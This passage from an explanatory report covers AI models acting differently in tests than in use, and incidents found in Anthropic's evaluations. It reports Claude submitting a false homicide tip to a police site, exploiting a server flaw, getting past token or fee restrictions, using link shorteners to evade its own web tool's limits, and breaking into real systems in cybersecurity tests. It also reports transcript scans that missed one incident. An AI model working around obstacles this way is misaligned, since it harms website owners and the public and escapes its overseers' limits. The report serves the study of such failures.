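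Nothing suggests that anyone wrote a rule telling Fable 5.2 to behave differently in tests, which makes the problem harder to investigate than Volkswagen's. Engineers could look for the steering-wheel check in the car's code, but a model's developers have to infer what it responds to by changing the prompt and counting how often its behavior changes. Without such a rule, a gap between its behavior in tests and in use doesn't prove an attempt to deceive anyone. OpenAI now tracks this gap directly, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits.

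### Failures that took months to notice

GPT-4o's flattery was so common that OpenAI recognised it within days. Rarer misbehaviour can take far longer to discover, even when the developer has a complete record of it. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the tip form, saying it might have information about a real case.

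The police learned of the false tip 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. A program that crashes usually produces an error message, but a false statement in a correctly completed form looks like any other submission. In this case, the spam filter also kept people from seeing it.

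Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the incidents into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local governments in the United States. In most of the incidents, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

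Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The failures happened in the company's own evaluations and internal use, not in customers' use of a released product. The delay is more significant because Anthropic had set the tasks itself.

An earlier investigation shows that a company can search its records and still miss an incident. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering material for METR, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed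 those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither rate is much use for predicting the next incident, because all four occurred in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. Measuring how Claude behaves under those conditions requires counting only the tests with that error, while measuring its behavior in ordinary use requires a different count.

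In those tests, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it had every reason to believe it was in a test. It broke into real systems, whereas Volkswagen's software behaved well when it recognised a test.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also switched off live web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. This protects the owners of real websites, but it makes the tests less like the work customers give the model. Anthropic will have to simulate the web well enough to make up for this difference. At OpenAI, an unrealistic replay system caused the largest forecast errors.
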